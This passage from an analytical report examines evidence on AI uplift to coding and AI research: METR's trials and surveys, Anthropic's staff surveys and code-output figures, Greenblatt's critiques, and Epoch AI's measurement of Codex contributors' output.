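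Agents also made time harder to measure. Suppose a task would take an hour by hand. With AI, a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and spends five minutes checking the result. AI appears to make no difference if the developer reports the whole hour, but appears to give a 6x speedup if they report only the ten minutes they spent on the task. Some participants told METR that this made their time difficult to report. Randomly assigning tasks can't correct for the problem, because it arises mostly when AI is allowed.

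METR noticed other problems that it judged to be smaller. Some developers said that the quality of their finished work differed between tasks with and without AI, for instance in the code or the number of tests they wrote, so the times were not always for equivalent work. Others were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the hardest tasks, the remaining tasks without AI would be easier on average than the tasks with AI, and AI would look less useful than it was.

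### How withheld tasks hide a speedup

An invented example shows how large the bias from withheld tasks can be. A developer has ten tasks. On eight of them, AI gives a speedup of 1.1x. On the other two it gives 5x, and the developer keeps these out of the trial so as not to risk doing them by hand. The trial then measures 1.1x, however many such developers take part and however fair the coin flip is. METR's equation works with the logarithm of time, so the matching average for all ten tasks is the geometric mean:

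(1.1⁸ × 5²)^(1/10) ≈ 1.49

The true figure is therefore about 1.5x, and the trial has missed most of the gain by missing a fifth of the tasks.

The geometric mean gives every task equal weight, regardless of length, but how much sooner the developer would finish all the work depends on the total hours. If each task takes two hours by hand, the ten tasks take 20 hours without AI and about 15.3 with it, a speedup of 1.3x. But if the two withheld tasks are 20-hour jobs, like those the METR participant avoided, the total falls from 56 hours to about 22.5, a speedup of 2.5x. The effect of withholding the two tasks therefore depends on their length, and a trial without them can't show whether that effect is small or large.

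There is some evidence for the example's assumption that developers withhold the tasks AI would speed up most. In the first trial, AI slowed developers down except on the tasks with the largest expected savings. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a similar pattern in the second trial's data. AI cut task time by 12% where the developer had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on other tasks.

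Over the whole dataset, TFD estimated that AI cut task time by 6%, a speed factor of 1.06x. TFD then made a rough correction for selection by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing half resembled the cases with the largest gains in the data. This gave a 20% cut, or 1.25x. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a high figure and did not offer it as a best guess. But 1.25x isn't an upper limit, because the correction can draw only on speedups that appear in the data, and the largest TFD estimated for any one developer was a 25% cut in time. The correction could therefore be too low if the missing tasks included much larger gains, such as a job that goes from 20 hours to two, a 90% cut.

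METR thinks its measured speedups are probably lower bounds on the true effect. It notes that selection seems to have affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that minority includes the heaviest users of AI. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much more.

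Even a true 1.5x speedup on all ten tasks would not mean that the developer's output was worth 1.5 times as much. Some participants told METR that agents had changed which tasks they took on. If the two withheld tasks are "Cadillac tasks", which nobody would bother to do by hand, the trial has missed a large time saving but not much value.

### Trials of 2026 agents

After the second trial, METR considered several new designs, including shorter experiments, better-paid experiments, and trials in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would drive away even more of those who refuse to give up AI. METR has also looked for evidence outside trials, for instance by analyzing 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff using Claude Code.

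In the autumn of 2026, METR piloted another design, in which everyone got the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud asked participants to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular use.) Each participant had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

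This design removes much of the selection problem. Participants can't withhold tasks, and because everyone gets a capable AI, developers who refuse to work without one have less reason to decline to take part. However, nobody in the comparison works without AI. The full speedup would be 1.8x multiplied by the speedup Opus 4.6 gave over unaided work, which the pilot didn't measure. If that were 1.2x, the total would be about 2.2x, and if it were 2x, the total would be 3.6x.

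The task is much closer to AI research than fixing bugs in an old open-source project is. But it is a single task with one clear number to improve, so participants and their agents could see at once whether a change had worked. Bravansky and Mahamud call what they measure "researcher uplift". It includes some deciding about what to try, which pure coding uplift would not, but it leaves out choosing the problem, which is also part of a researcher's work.

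A much larger trial tested whether coding agents help people whose main job is research, though in social science. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers recruited researchers who had not adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code starting in March 2026. Over six months, these researchers started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they did not submit or post more papers.

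Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to more papers, or they may have been easy to start and not worth finishing. The control group received no special access but could still use AI, and 35% of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given Claude Code. The gaps for other uses were only slightly larger. If free access changed how only a minority of researchers worked, the 14% average would understate the effect on that minority. The sample also excluded early adopters of agents, who were already producing more research than the others, although that could be because more productive researchers adopt new tools sooner.

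### From open-source maintenance to AI research

METR ran its first trial to get early warning of AI speeding up AI research, and it hoped to recruit developers whose projects were relevant to that research. It advertised in machine learning forums and searched for projects tagged "deep-learning" or "llm". But maintaining widely used machine learning software is a different job from finding out how to train a better model.

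Maintainers change code that thousands of other people depend on, and reviewers will reject a correct fix if it lacks tests or documentation. Much of a researcher's code, by contrast, only has to work long enough to answer a question. Separately from the trial, Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence on agents working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several of the same projects. The agents could often write the core of a fix, but they typically left out important tests and documentation or broke the project's formatting rules. Those flaws would hardly matter in a throwaway plotting script, so AI could speed up the researcher even where it slowed the maintainer down.

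But other features of AI research could make AI less useful than in the trials. An AI company's training code can also be large and complicated, and depend on unwritten knowledge. Mistakes can do more harm in research. In an open-source project, a reviewer usually sees a subtle bug before it does harm, while a subtle bug in an experiment can waste a week of chip time or, worse, produce a believable wrong answer. Nobody can tell from bug fixes alone which of these differences matters more, so the speed factors from the trials could be too high or too low for a researcher's code.

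The trials also began after the developer had decided what to do. METR asked for tasks that were already defined and fairly short, and it excluded design discussions and reviews of other people's code. In research, choosing which experiment to run can matter more than how quickly someone codes it. A trial that starts from a given list of tasks can't show whether AI improves the list, or whether the extra experiments made possible by faster coding would have to wait for chips.

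Timing limits the comparison as well. Most of the work in the first trial took place in February and March 2025, and AI 2027's 1.5x multiplier is for early 2026, a year later. The trial's 0.84x doesn't contradict the small positive effect that Lifland and Jurkovic guessed for the tools of 2022 to 2024, because they were estimating algorithmic progress and METR was timing code maintenance. It does undermine one reason for believing such a guess, that people who use the tools feel faster. The second trial is closer in time to the 1.5x, but OpenBrain's researchers in the story use a leading lab's internal models on that lab's own problems, and the trial's participants did not.

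## What staff report: surveys of engineers and researchers

Surveys can reach people the trials missed, including employees of a leading lab who use its internal models on its own research problems. Anthropic has surveyed its staff repeatedly since 2025. Their average answer was 1.5x in August 2025, and by autumn 2026 some were informally reporting about 12x. But the respondents, the questions and the method of averaging all changed, which could account for part of the rise.

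### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work and being 50% more productive (1.5x) because of it. They estimated that twelve months earlier they had used Claude in 28% of their work and been 20% more productive. About one in seven thought Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

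Anthropic staff also reported that, with Claude, they spent a little less time on almost every kind of task and produced considerably more. Some spent much more time on tasks, usually because they had to debug or tidy Claude's code, but sometimes because they persisted with something they would previously have abandoned.

The survey was not anonymous, and the respondents work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. About half volunteered after seeing the survey on internal chat channels, and the rest came from a group of 207 whom Anthropic messaged directly, 31% of whom replied. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond and that memories of the previous year may be unreliable. It also suggests that METR's finding that developers overestimate AI's help might apply less to its staff, because in interviews they described keeping for themselves the kinds of work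 AI did badly in METR's trial, such as tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge of a codebase. Good delegation would make a real gain more likely, but it doesn't show that people can judge its size.

The next two surveys appeared in system cards, the documents in which Anthropic describes its tests of a new model. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, a threshold in its safety policy. In November 2025, it surveyed 18 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.5, most of them among the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code. Each spent over two hours testing the model on their own research tasks and then estimated their productivity gain. The median was 100%, or 2x, and the mean was 220%, or 3.2x. None thought the model met the threshold. Most would rather have lost the new model than Claude Code, which suggests much of the gain came from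 the software around the model.

In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, deliberately including some who were not heavy users. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, or 1.3x to 8x. The median was again 2x, but the mean fell to 152%, or 2.5x. Anthropic described these results as more modest than those of earlier surveys that had focused on heavy users, so the lower mean is not evidence that the newer model helped less. With so few respondents, the mean also depends heavily on individual answers. Without the 700% estimate, it would have been about 2.2x.

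Anthropic published the best-known figure with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It had asked technical staff how much the model raised their productivity "relative to zero AI assistance". The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. METR describes the survey as a 130-person Slack poll.

Anthropic estimated that its overall research progress had sped up by less than 2x, rather than 4x, partly because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Staff had therefore at first overrated the model in at least these cases, although Anthropic points out that it followed up only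 positive claims.

In a separate survey of 18 staff, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it at least an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, reported that most staff did not expect Mythos to become a full replacement, but that they were close to evenly split on whether it could handle ambiguous tasks lasting a week.

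The most recent figure, an uplift of about 12x, has the least supporting evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models were giving them this uplift, but doesn't say how many people responded or what they were asked.

| Date | Respondents | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Average 1.5x |
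| November 2025 | 18 staff, mostly very heavy users | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| February 2026 | 16 staff, including lighter users | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| April 2026 | About 130 technical staff | Geometric mean about 4x |
| Autumn 2026 | Unknown number, informal | About 12x |

The different averages make the trend harder to interpret. If three people answer 1.3x, 2x and 8x, the median is 2x, the geometric mean is about 2.75x and the ordinary mean is about 3.8x. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers, so the rise from 2.5x for Opus 4.6 to 4x for Mythos would look larger if Anthropic had used geometric means for both. But the Mythos group was also about eight times as large and may have had a different mix of jobs.

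### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so the survey of 16 people became the main evidence for the company's conclusion that the model could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines how well the survey supports that conclusion. METR saw the questionnaire, which Anthropic had not published.

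The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a person who thought the chance was 45% and a person who thought it was zero would both have chosen it. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

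METR also thought the survey's wording could encourage answers that made the model look less capable. The survey's title named the safety level it would help rule in or out, and the introduction called it one of the main inputs to that decision. The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Eleven of the 16 respondents chose "unlikely". Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their views. It had some reason to, since several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as very low estimates of their own productivity gain. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that people might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation, though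 it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. METR also found that one of the five had never answered the question directly, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field. It also argued that full automation was too narrow a standard, because an AI that ran all the experiments while people set the direction could greatly speed up research without replacing anyone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but made no redactions.

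Most of these criticisms concern the question about replacing researchers, where METR feared that the answers understated what AI could do. In METR's own trial, developers overstated how much AI helped them. The same 16 survey respondents also estimated their productivity gains, and both biases could have affected their answers. The median of 2x could therefore be too low or too high, though METR's trial gives more direct evidence that it is too high.

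### METR's survey of technical workers

METR ran its own, more detailed survey between February and April 2026. After removing ten people whose answers were badly inconsistent, it had 349 respondents. Of these, 129 were academics or PhD students, 87 were software engineers, 71 were researchers, and 48 ran companies or managed staff. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years and using AI agents for 7 months.

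Besides the questions about months of work and copies of the respondent, METR asked a third question about value: what fraction of it people would have produced without AI. It also asked separately about speed. The medians for the three value questions were between 1.4x and 2x, while the median for speed was 3x.

On one of the value questions, the median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The recalled figure is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at about that time, when AI was slowing them down. This suggests that the survey's respondents were remembering how helpful AI had felt, but it doesn't show that their true uplift was below 1x, because the two groups were different people doing different work.

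The answers were less consistent than METR had hoped. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's value should also estimate that they would have produced about half as much value in one month without AI, but the two questions gave noticeably different results. METR had also expected higher answers to the question about copies, but these did not clearly appear. Answers to the different questions were moderately correlated, so people who reported a high uplift on one tended to do so on the others.

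METR's survey sample was not representative. METR found people through GitHub, university directories, social media and its own networks, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and people who used AI more reported larger gains, so a typical software engineer might report smaller gains.

METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group it examined. METR weakly favours the explanation that they answered more accurately because they knew about its finding on overestimates. But they could also have overcorrected, or their work might suit AI less well. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI judge estimated how long tasks done with Claude Code would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings for the seven technical staff in the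 analysis ranged from about 1.5x to 13x in January 2026. So large time savings on tasks done with AI are compatible with modest gains in value, even within one organisation.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave answers of 10x or more on at least two value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions of what agents could do did not match its own experience. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two. The check was informal and covered only the most extreme answers, which are likely to be the least reliable, so it does not estimate the error in an ordinary answer of 2x.

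### Why speed answers are higher than value answers

METR's example of the difference is an academic who uses AI to make a small website. Suppose the website takes 4 hours of a 40-hour week but would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, by hand. AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours of work. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the speedup is 3.9x. But the academic gained one small website in exchange for four hours of ordinary work.

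The website is a "Cadillac task". A question about speed on the tasks people actually did counts all 120 hours, while a question about value counts only what the website is worth. METR had expected many cases like this one, so it was surprised that its survey found a gap as small as 3x for speed against 1.4x to 2x for value. Some respondents may have answered the value questions by thinking about speed.

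In Anthropic's 2025 study, staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. Their examples included data dashboards, extra documentation and small fixes to code that had long annoyed people. If 59% of all work involved Claude, these tasks made up about 16% of the total (0.59 × 0.27).

Treating both percentages as shares of output gives a rough correction to the reported 1.5x. If a person produces 1.5 times as much as before and 16% of that is extra tasks, they produce about 1.26 times as much of everything else (1.5 × 0.84). The value uplift is then 1.26x if the extra tasks are worthless and 1.5x if they are as valuable as the rest. It could be higher than 1.5x if some of the extra tasks are especially valuable. One researcher, for instance, ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem.

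METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, and so overestimate their productivity gains. If they answered the Mythos poll this way, and the ratio of speed to value was the same as in METR's survey, the reported 4x would correspond to a value uplift of roughly 1.9x to 2.7x. That range also assumes the speed answers were accurate.

### Greenblatt's reply to the 4x figure

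Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the 4x cannot be a researcher uplift. That would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if every employee did four hours of work in each hour.

Greenblatt considered a 4x uplift very unlikely, but said that it would shorten their forecasts if it were true. Their median for an AI that could take over coding at an AI company would have moved from four years away to about 1.3. Their median for an AI that matched human researchers at AI research would have moved from five years to about 2.5. Almost all of the change comes from the fact that a model that useful would already be much closer to automating research than Greenblatt had thought. The faster progress that the model would cause matters much less.

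Greenblatt estimated a researcher uplift of about 1.55x for Mythos, or 1.75x counting only research engineering. They based this partly on conversations with Anthropic employees, and believed that those who had thought carefully about the question put the uplift closer to 1.5x than to 4x. They called the estimate imprecise and had low confidence in it. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, they estimated about 1.3x for Opus 4.5, while Anthropic's heavy users of that model had reported a median of 2x.

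The 4x figure is less surprising if respondents were estimating a different quantity. Greenblatt suggests they may have estimated how much longer a company would take to do last week's work without AI. A researcher who spent the week on tasks that suited Mythos could truthfully answer 4x or more, but might gain much less on the work they would have chosen without AI.

Anthropic's interpretation of the poll also suggests that the poll measured something other than researcher uplift. The company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the 4x uplift it had observed, or about 40x. Greenblatt thought a researcher uplift of about 5x would be enough, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x. Either Anthropic expects researcher uplift to speed up overall progress much less than the others do, or its 4x corresponds to a much smaller researcher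 uplift. Greenblatt found the second explanation acceptable but wanted Anthropic to state it, because the poll was almost the only direct public evidence about a model that outsiders could not use.

Readers of the post proposed other reasons for high answers. One suggested that people who have just received a new model think of the tasks that used to fill their days and are now quick, but haven't yet noticed the slow tasks that have replaced them. The same reader argued that an average of individual speedups is a poor measure of an organisation's speedup, since work moves only as fast as its tightest bottleneck. Greenblatt agreed with the second point but doubted that it was the main reason for the gap between 4x and their own estimate.

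Another reader quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said on a podcast in February 2026 that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. The median answer in Anthropic's survey that month was 2x. Amodei seems to have meant the pace of the company's work as a whole, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. People can sincerely give very different answers about the same tools when the question is loosely defined.

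Greenblatt's argument concerns the models of April 2026, but the informal 12x figure from the following autumn raises the same problem at a larger scale. Cotra treats that figure more favourably. Cotra uses METR's inside study of Anthropic to estimate how much researcher uplift would explain the company's faster progress, and gets about 10x. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain and thinks a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible. If both Greenblatt's 1.55x and Cotra's 10x were right, researcher uplift would have grown more than sixfold in about seven months, while the self-reports only tripled. It seems more likely that at least one of the estimates is well off. The 12x figure gives Cotra's estimate some support, but Cotra's calculation is rough and the answers behind the 12x are undocumented.

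### Why surveys are still worth running

METR keeps using surveys, despite its own evidence that people misjudge how AI affects them, because the alternatives have different weaknesses. Benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to grade and may exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Randomized trials are expensive, and become more so as working without AI slows people down more. Records of how people use AI are plentiful but hard to interpret. A survey is cheap, can cover a person's whole job and is easy to run inside an AI company. Greenblatt criticized Anthropic's poll but still considers well-informed views from inside the companies among the best evidence on researcher uplift, especially for unreleased models.

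Surveys have generally shown larger gains than experiments, but timing may explain part of the difference. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when AI agents were much more capable. METR knows of only one study that compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure. That study, METR's own first trial of 16 developers, is therefore the best evidence that surveys exaggerate.

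The median respondent in METR's survey also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which is consistent with believing that the tools are very useful. METR considers this weak support because the question was hypothetical, salaries had to be estimated with an AI model, and some people's answers exceeded their estimated pay. What employees would pay may also differ greatly from what the tools are worth to their employer, who gets most of the benefit.

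Repeated surveys can show how uplift is changing even if every answer is too high. If people always reported 1.5 times their true uplift, a rise in their answers from 1.3x to 2x would still mean that uplift had grown by about 54%, because the error would cancel out. This method doesn't work for Anthropic's series, because each survey had different respondents. METR's respondents gave answers for several dates, but they answered for the earlier date from memory.

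METR and Greenblatt propose somewhat different improvements. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, use larger samples, and survey managers or staff who study productivity, who may be less biased than the people using the tools. Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and are interested in AI forecasting, even if they are not typical of the company, and would prefer that an outside organisation run the surveys in the same way at every AI company. A large sample reduces chance errors, but it doesn't help if most respondents misunderstand the question. A small group of forecasters would understand it better, though they might share the same assumptions about where AI is heading.

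METR also wants to survey the same participants again. It could then compare their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 with what they report that month.

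## How much code AI writes, and how much more gets written

Counts of code come from a company's records, so unlike surveys they don't depend on how productive people feel. Some companies publish the share of their new code that AI writes, which at Google rose from a quarter to three quarters in eighteen months. But AI can write a very high share of the code while speeding up work only a little. The amount of code each person produces is more informative, and at Anthropic it has grown several times over. However, some of that growth is longer code for the same job, or code that hardly matters.

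### Amodei's forecast and the shares companies report

In a March 2025 talk, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it. He did not say whose code the forecast covered or how to count it.

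To measure how much of its code AI writes, a company can count the characters developers accept from an autocomplete tool, the AI-written lines merged into its shared codebase, or the commits (saved bundles of changes) that AI produced. It can also include or leave out scripts that someone runs once and deletes.

The forecast is most likely to be true if it covers only Anthropic's own code. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt checked that version about seven months after the forecast, partly by talking to Anthropic employees. He found that AI was writing around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but more like 50% across the company. Counting every script that was at all useful would have brought the share closer to 90%. Amodei had told an interviewer that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that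 it held on many teams but not uniformly. Greenblatt concluded that the forecast had not come true, and expected a reasonable version of it to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made the original forecast.

In May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but they counted scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is somewhat conservative, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines come from older programs that generate code. So Claude may have been writing 90% of the merged code by then, but it wasn't doing so within six months of the forecast.

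Google first reported in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its "new code", according to Fortune (2024). Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing the latest figure, 75% of new code, as code that AI generated and engineers approved. The quote doesn't specify whether Google counts characters, lines or something else. Microsoft's figure was roughly 30% in mid-2025, according to AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months*, which doesn't explain what Microsoft counted.

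| Date | Company | Share AI wrote | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | Over 25% | New code |
| April 2025 | Google | About 30% | New code |
| Mid-2025 | Microsoft | About 30% | Unclear |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | New code |
| Autumn 2025 | Anthropic | About 50% | Merged lines, Greenblatt's estimate |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code that engineers approved |
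| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged lines traced to Claude |

If Amodei meant all the world's code, the forecast missed by much more. AI Productivity concluded this after twelve months, but partly by citing Google's 2024 figure, which predates the forecast. A survey by the software company Sonar is better evidence. Its 1,149 respondents estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports. That count is generous because it includes assisted code, yet it is less than half of 90%. An analysis of 30 million GitHub contributions, described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, found that programmers in the United States were writing about a third of new functions with AI support by the end of 2024. Amodei's forecast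 required that share to almost triple in nine months.

### Why a 90% share doesn't mean 10x speed

If AI writes 90% of the code, it is tempting to conclude that people have only a tenth of the work left and so finish ten times as fast. But someone has to tell the AI what to write and check what it produces. Suppose AI writes a share s of the code, and prompting and review take a fraction c of the time that writing the same code by hand would have taken. Then:

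speed factor = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s × c)

With s at 90% and c at 60%, coding goes 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 1.56 times as fast.

| Share AI writes | Prompting and review take 60% of the old time | 20% | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.11x | 1.25x | 1.33x |
| 50% | 1.25x | 1.67x | 2x |
| 75% | 1.43x | 2.5x | 4x |
| 90% | 1.56x | 3.57x | 10x |

If prompting and review stayed at 60% of the time needed to write the code by hand, the rise in Google's AI-written share from 25% to 75% would have increased coding speed only from 1.11x to 1.43x. With the share fixed at 90%, cutting prompting and review from 60% to 20% would more than double coding speed without changing the published share. If checking the AI's code takes longer than writing it by hand would have, coding slows down no matter how much of the code the AI writes.

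Greenblatt guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, engineers would be less than twice as productive. A reader of the post was surprised and expected at least 4x, reasoning that developers at a good company are responsible for the quality of whatever they merge. But checking that quality takes time. For a 90% share to give 4x, prompting the AI and reviewing its code could take no more than a sixth of the time engineers would have spent writing that code themselves.

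Anthropic's staff reported a speedup much smaller than 4x in autumn 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the staff estimated only 20% to 40%, when AI was probably already writing most of the committed code. If they meant coding alone and AI wrote half of the code, prompting and review took 43% to 67% as long as writing that half by hand would have. If they meant all their work, coding must have sped up by more than 20% to 40%.

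The formula also assumes that people want the same code as before. Suppose a researcher still writes 1,000 lines of experiments by hand each month and now has AI write 9,000 lines of dashboards. AI writes 90% of the researcher's code, but the experiments are no further along. Greenblatt thinks such easy-to-write, low-value code pushes the share up a good deal. So does the heavy use of AI tools at the companies that build them, where people use the tools as much as possible to test them and learn how they work.

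The share of code written by AI also can't exceed 100%, so it becomes less useful as it nears that limit. In *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, Fraga (2026) reports that by October 2026 Pichai considered the figure no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead.

### The 8x figure from Anthropic

The amount of code has no such ceiling. Anthropic found that its engineers merged about the same number of lines per day from 2021 to 2024. The number began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when the models could work alone for longer. Kwa gives the quarterly figures as multiples of the 2021–2024 level.

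| Quarter | Merged lines per contributor |
|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 1x |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5x |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x |

Growth may have slowed less in the second quarter than the table suggests. Kwa thinks the 8x figure may cover only about the first half of that quarter, and a simple extrapolation would give a multiple above 10x by the end of the quarter.

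Anthropic describes the baseline inconsistently, as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. Output was flat until the end of 2024, so 2024 and 2021–2024 give the same baseline. If the baseline includes 2025, it is higher than the 2024 level, and growth since 2024 would be somewhat more than 8x.

The average also depends on who is counted. Anthropic counts anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months as an active contributor. The average would fall if salespeople started making small changes with Claude's help, and it would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, even if nobody had sped up. Kwa thinks the second effect is unlikely to be large.

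If Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's merged code and each engineer merges eight times as much as before, Claude's code alone is 6.4 times what an engineer used to merge. Most of it must be additional code, since it is far more than Claude could have taken over from people. The remaining 20% is 1.6 times the old amount, which is too much for people to have typed if, as Kwa believes, they now write very little by hand. Much of it is probably automatically generated code, or Claude's code that Anthropic failed to trace.

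Some of the additional work is plainly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. As with a "Cadillac task", the time the work would have taken by hand doesn't measure its value. Kwa also gives much less valuable examples from METR, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, or a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

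Anthropic calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad their code. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Kwa still derives a researcher uplift of more than 2x from the 8x figure, using assumptions about how coding and other research work combine.

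### How much of the growth is wordiness

AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. Ten developers in METR's first trial finished tasks both with AI allowed and without it. Kwa reports that their pull requests added roughly 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57).

In the same trial, AI made tasks take 19% longer. Measured in lines per hour, the developers would still have looked about 1.5 times as productive with AI (1.83 ÷ 1.19). That figure is approximate because the two estimates come from slightly different groups, but lines per hour can rise by about that much without developers finishing tasks any faster.

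Dividing Anthropic's 8x by the central estimate gives 4.4x, and dividing it by the ends of the interval gives 3.1x to 6.6x. These figures assume that 2026 models write code as verbose as that of early 2025 models, which nobody has tested.

Kwa argues that wordiness can't explain most of the growth in Anthropic's code output from 2.5x to 8x. The switch from human to AI style happens only once, and AI was already writing most of the code when output stood at 2.5x. Anecdotally, newer models are also not much wordier than earlier ones. This argument is persuasive about the models' style, but Kwa also notes that people who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, and unread code can become bloated whichever model wrote it.

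### Human effort behind OpenAI's Codex

Epoch AI tried to measure OpenAI's coding output in hours of work instead of lines of code. It studied 7,524 pull requests that engineers merged into the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models each estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed to make the same change without AI, and Epoch AI took the median. It then added up the hours per day for each of 41 core contributors.

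| Quarter | Days of work in the data | Days worth 12 or more unassisted hours | Days worth 24 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No engineer working alone could complete more than 24 unassisted hours' worth of work in a day. Epoch AI highlights a rise in the share of such days from 2% to 8% in a year, but the 2% represents just two days of work, soon after the repository opened. Measured from the third quarter of 2025, which has four times as much data, the share increased more than tenfold. Most of that increase came in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's output per contributor was also rising fast.

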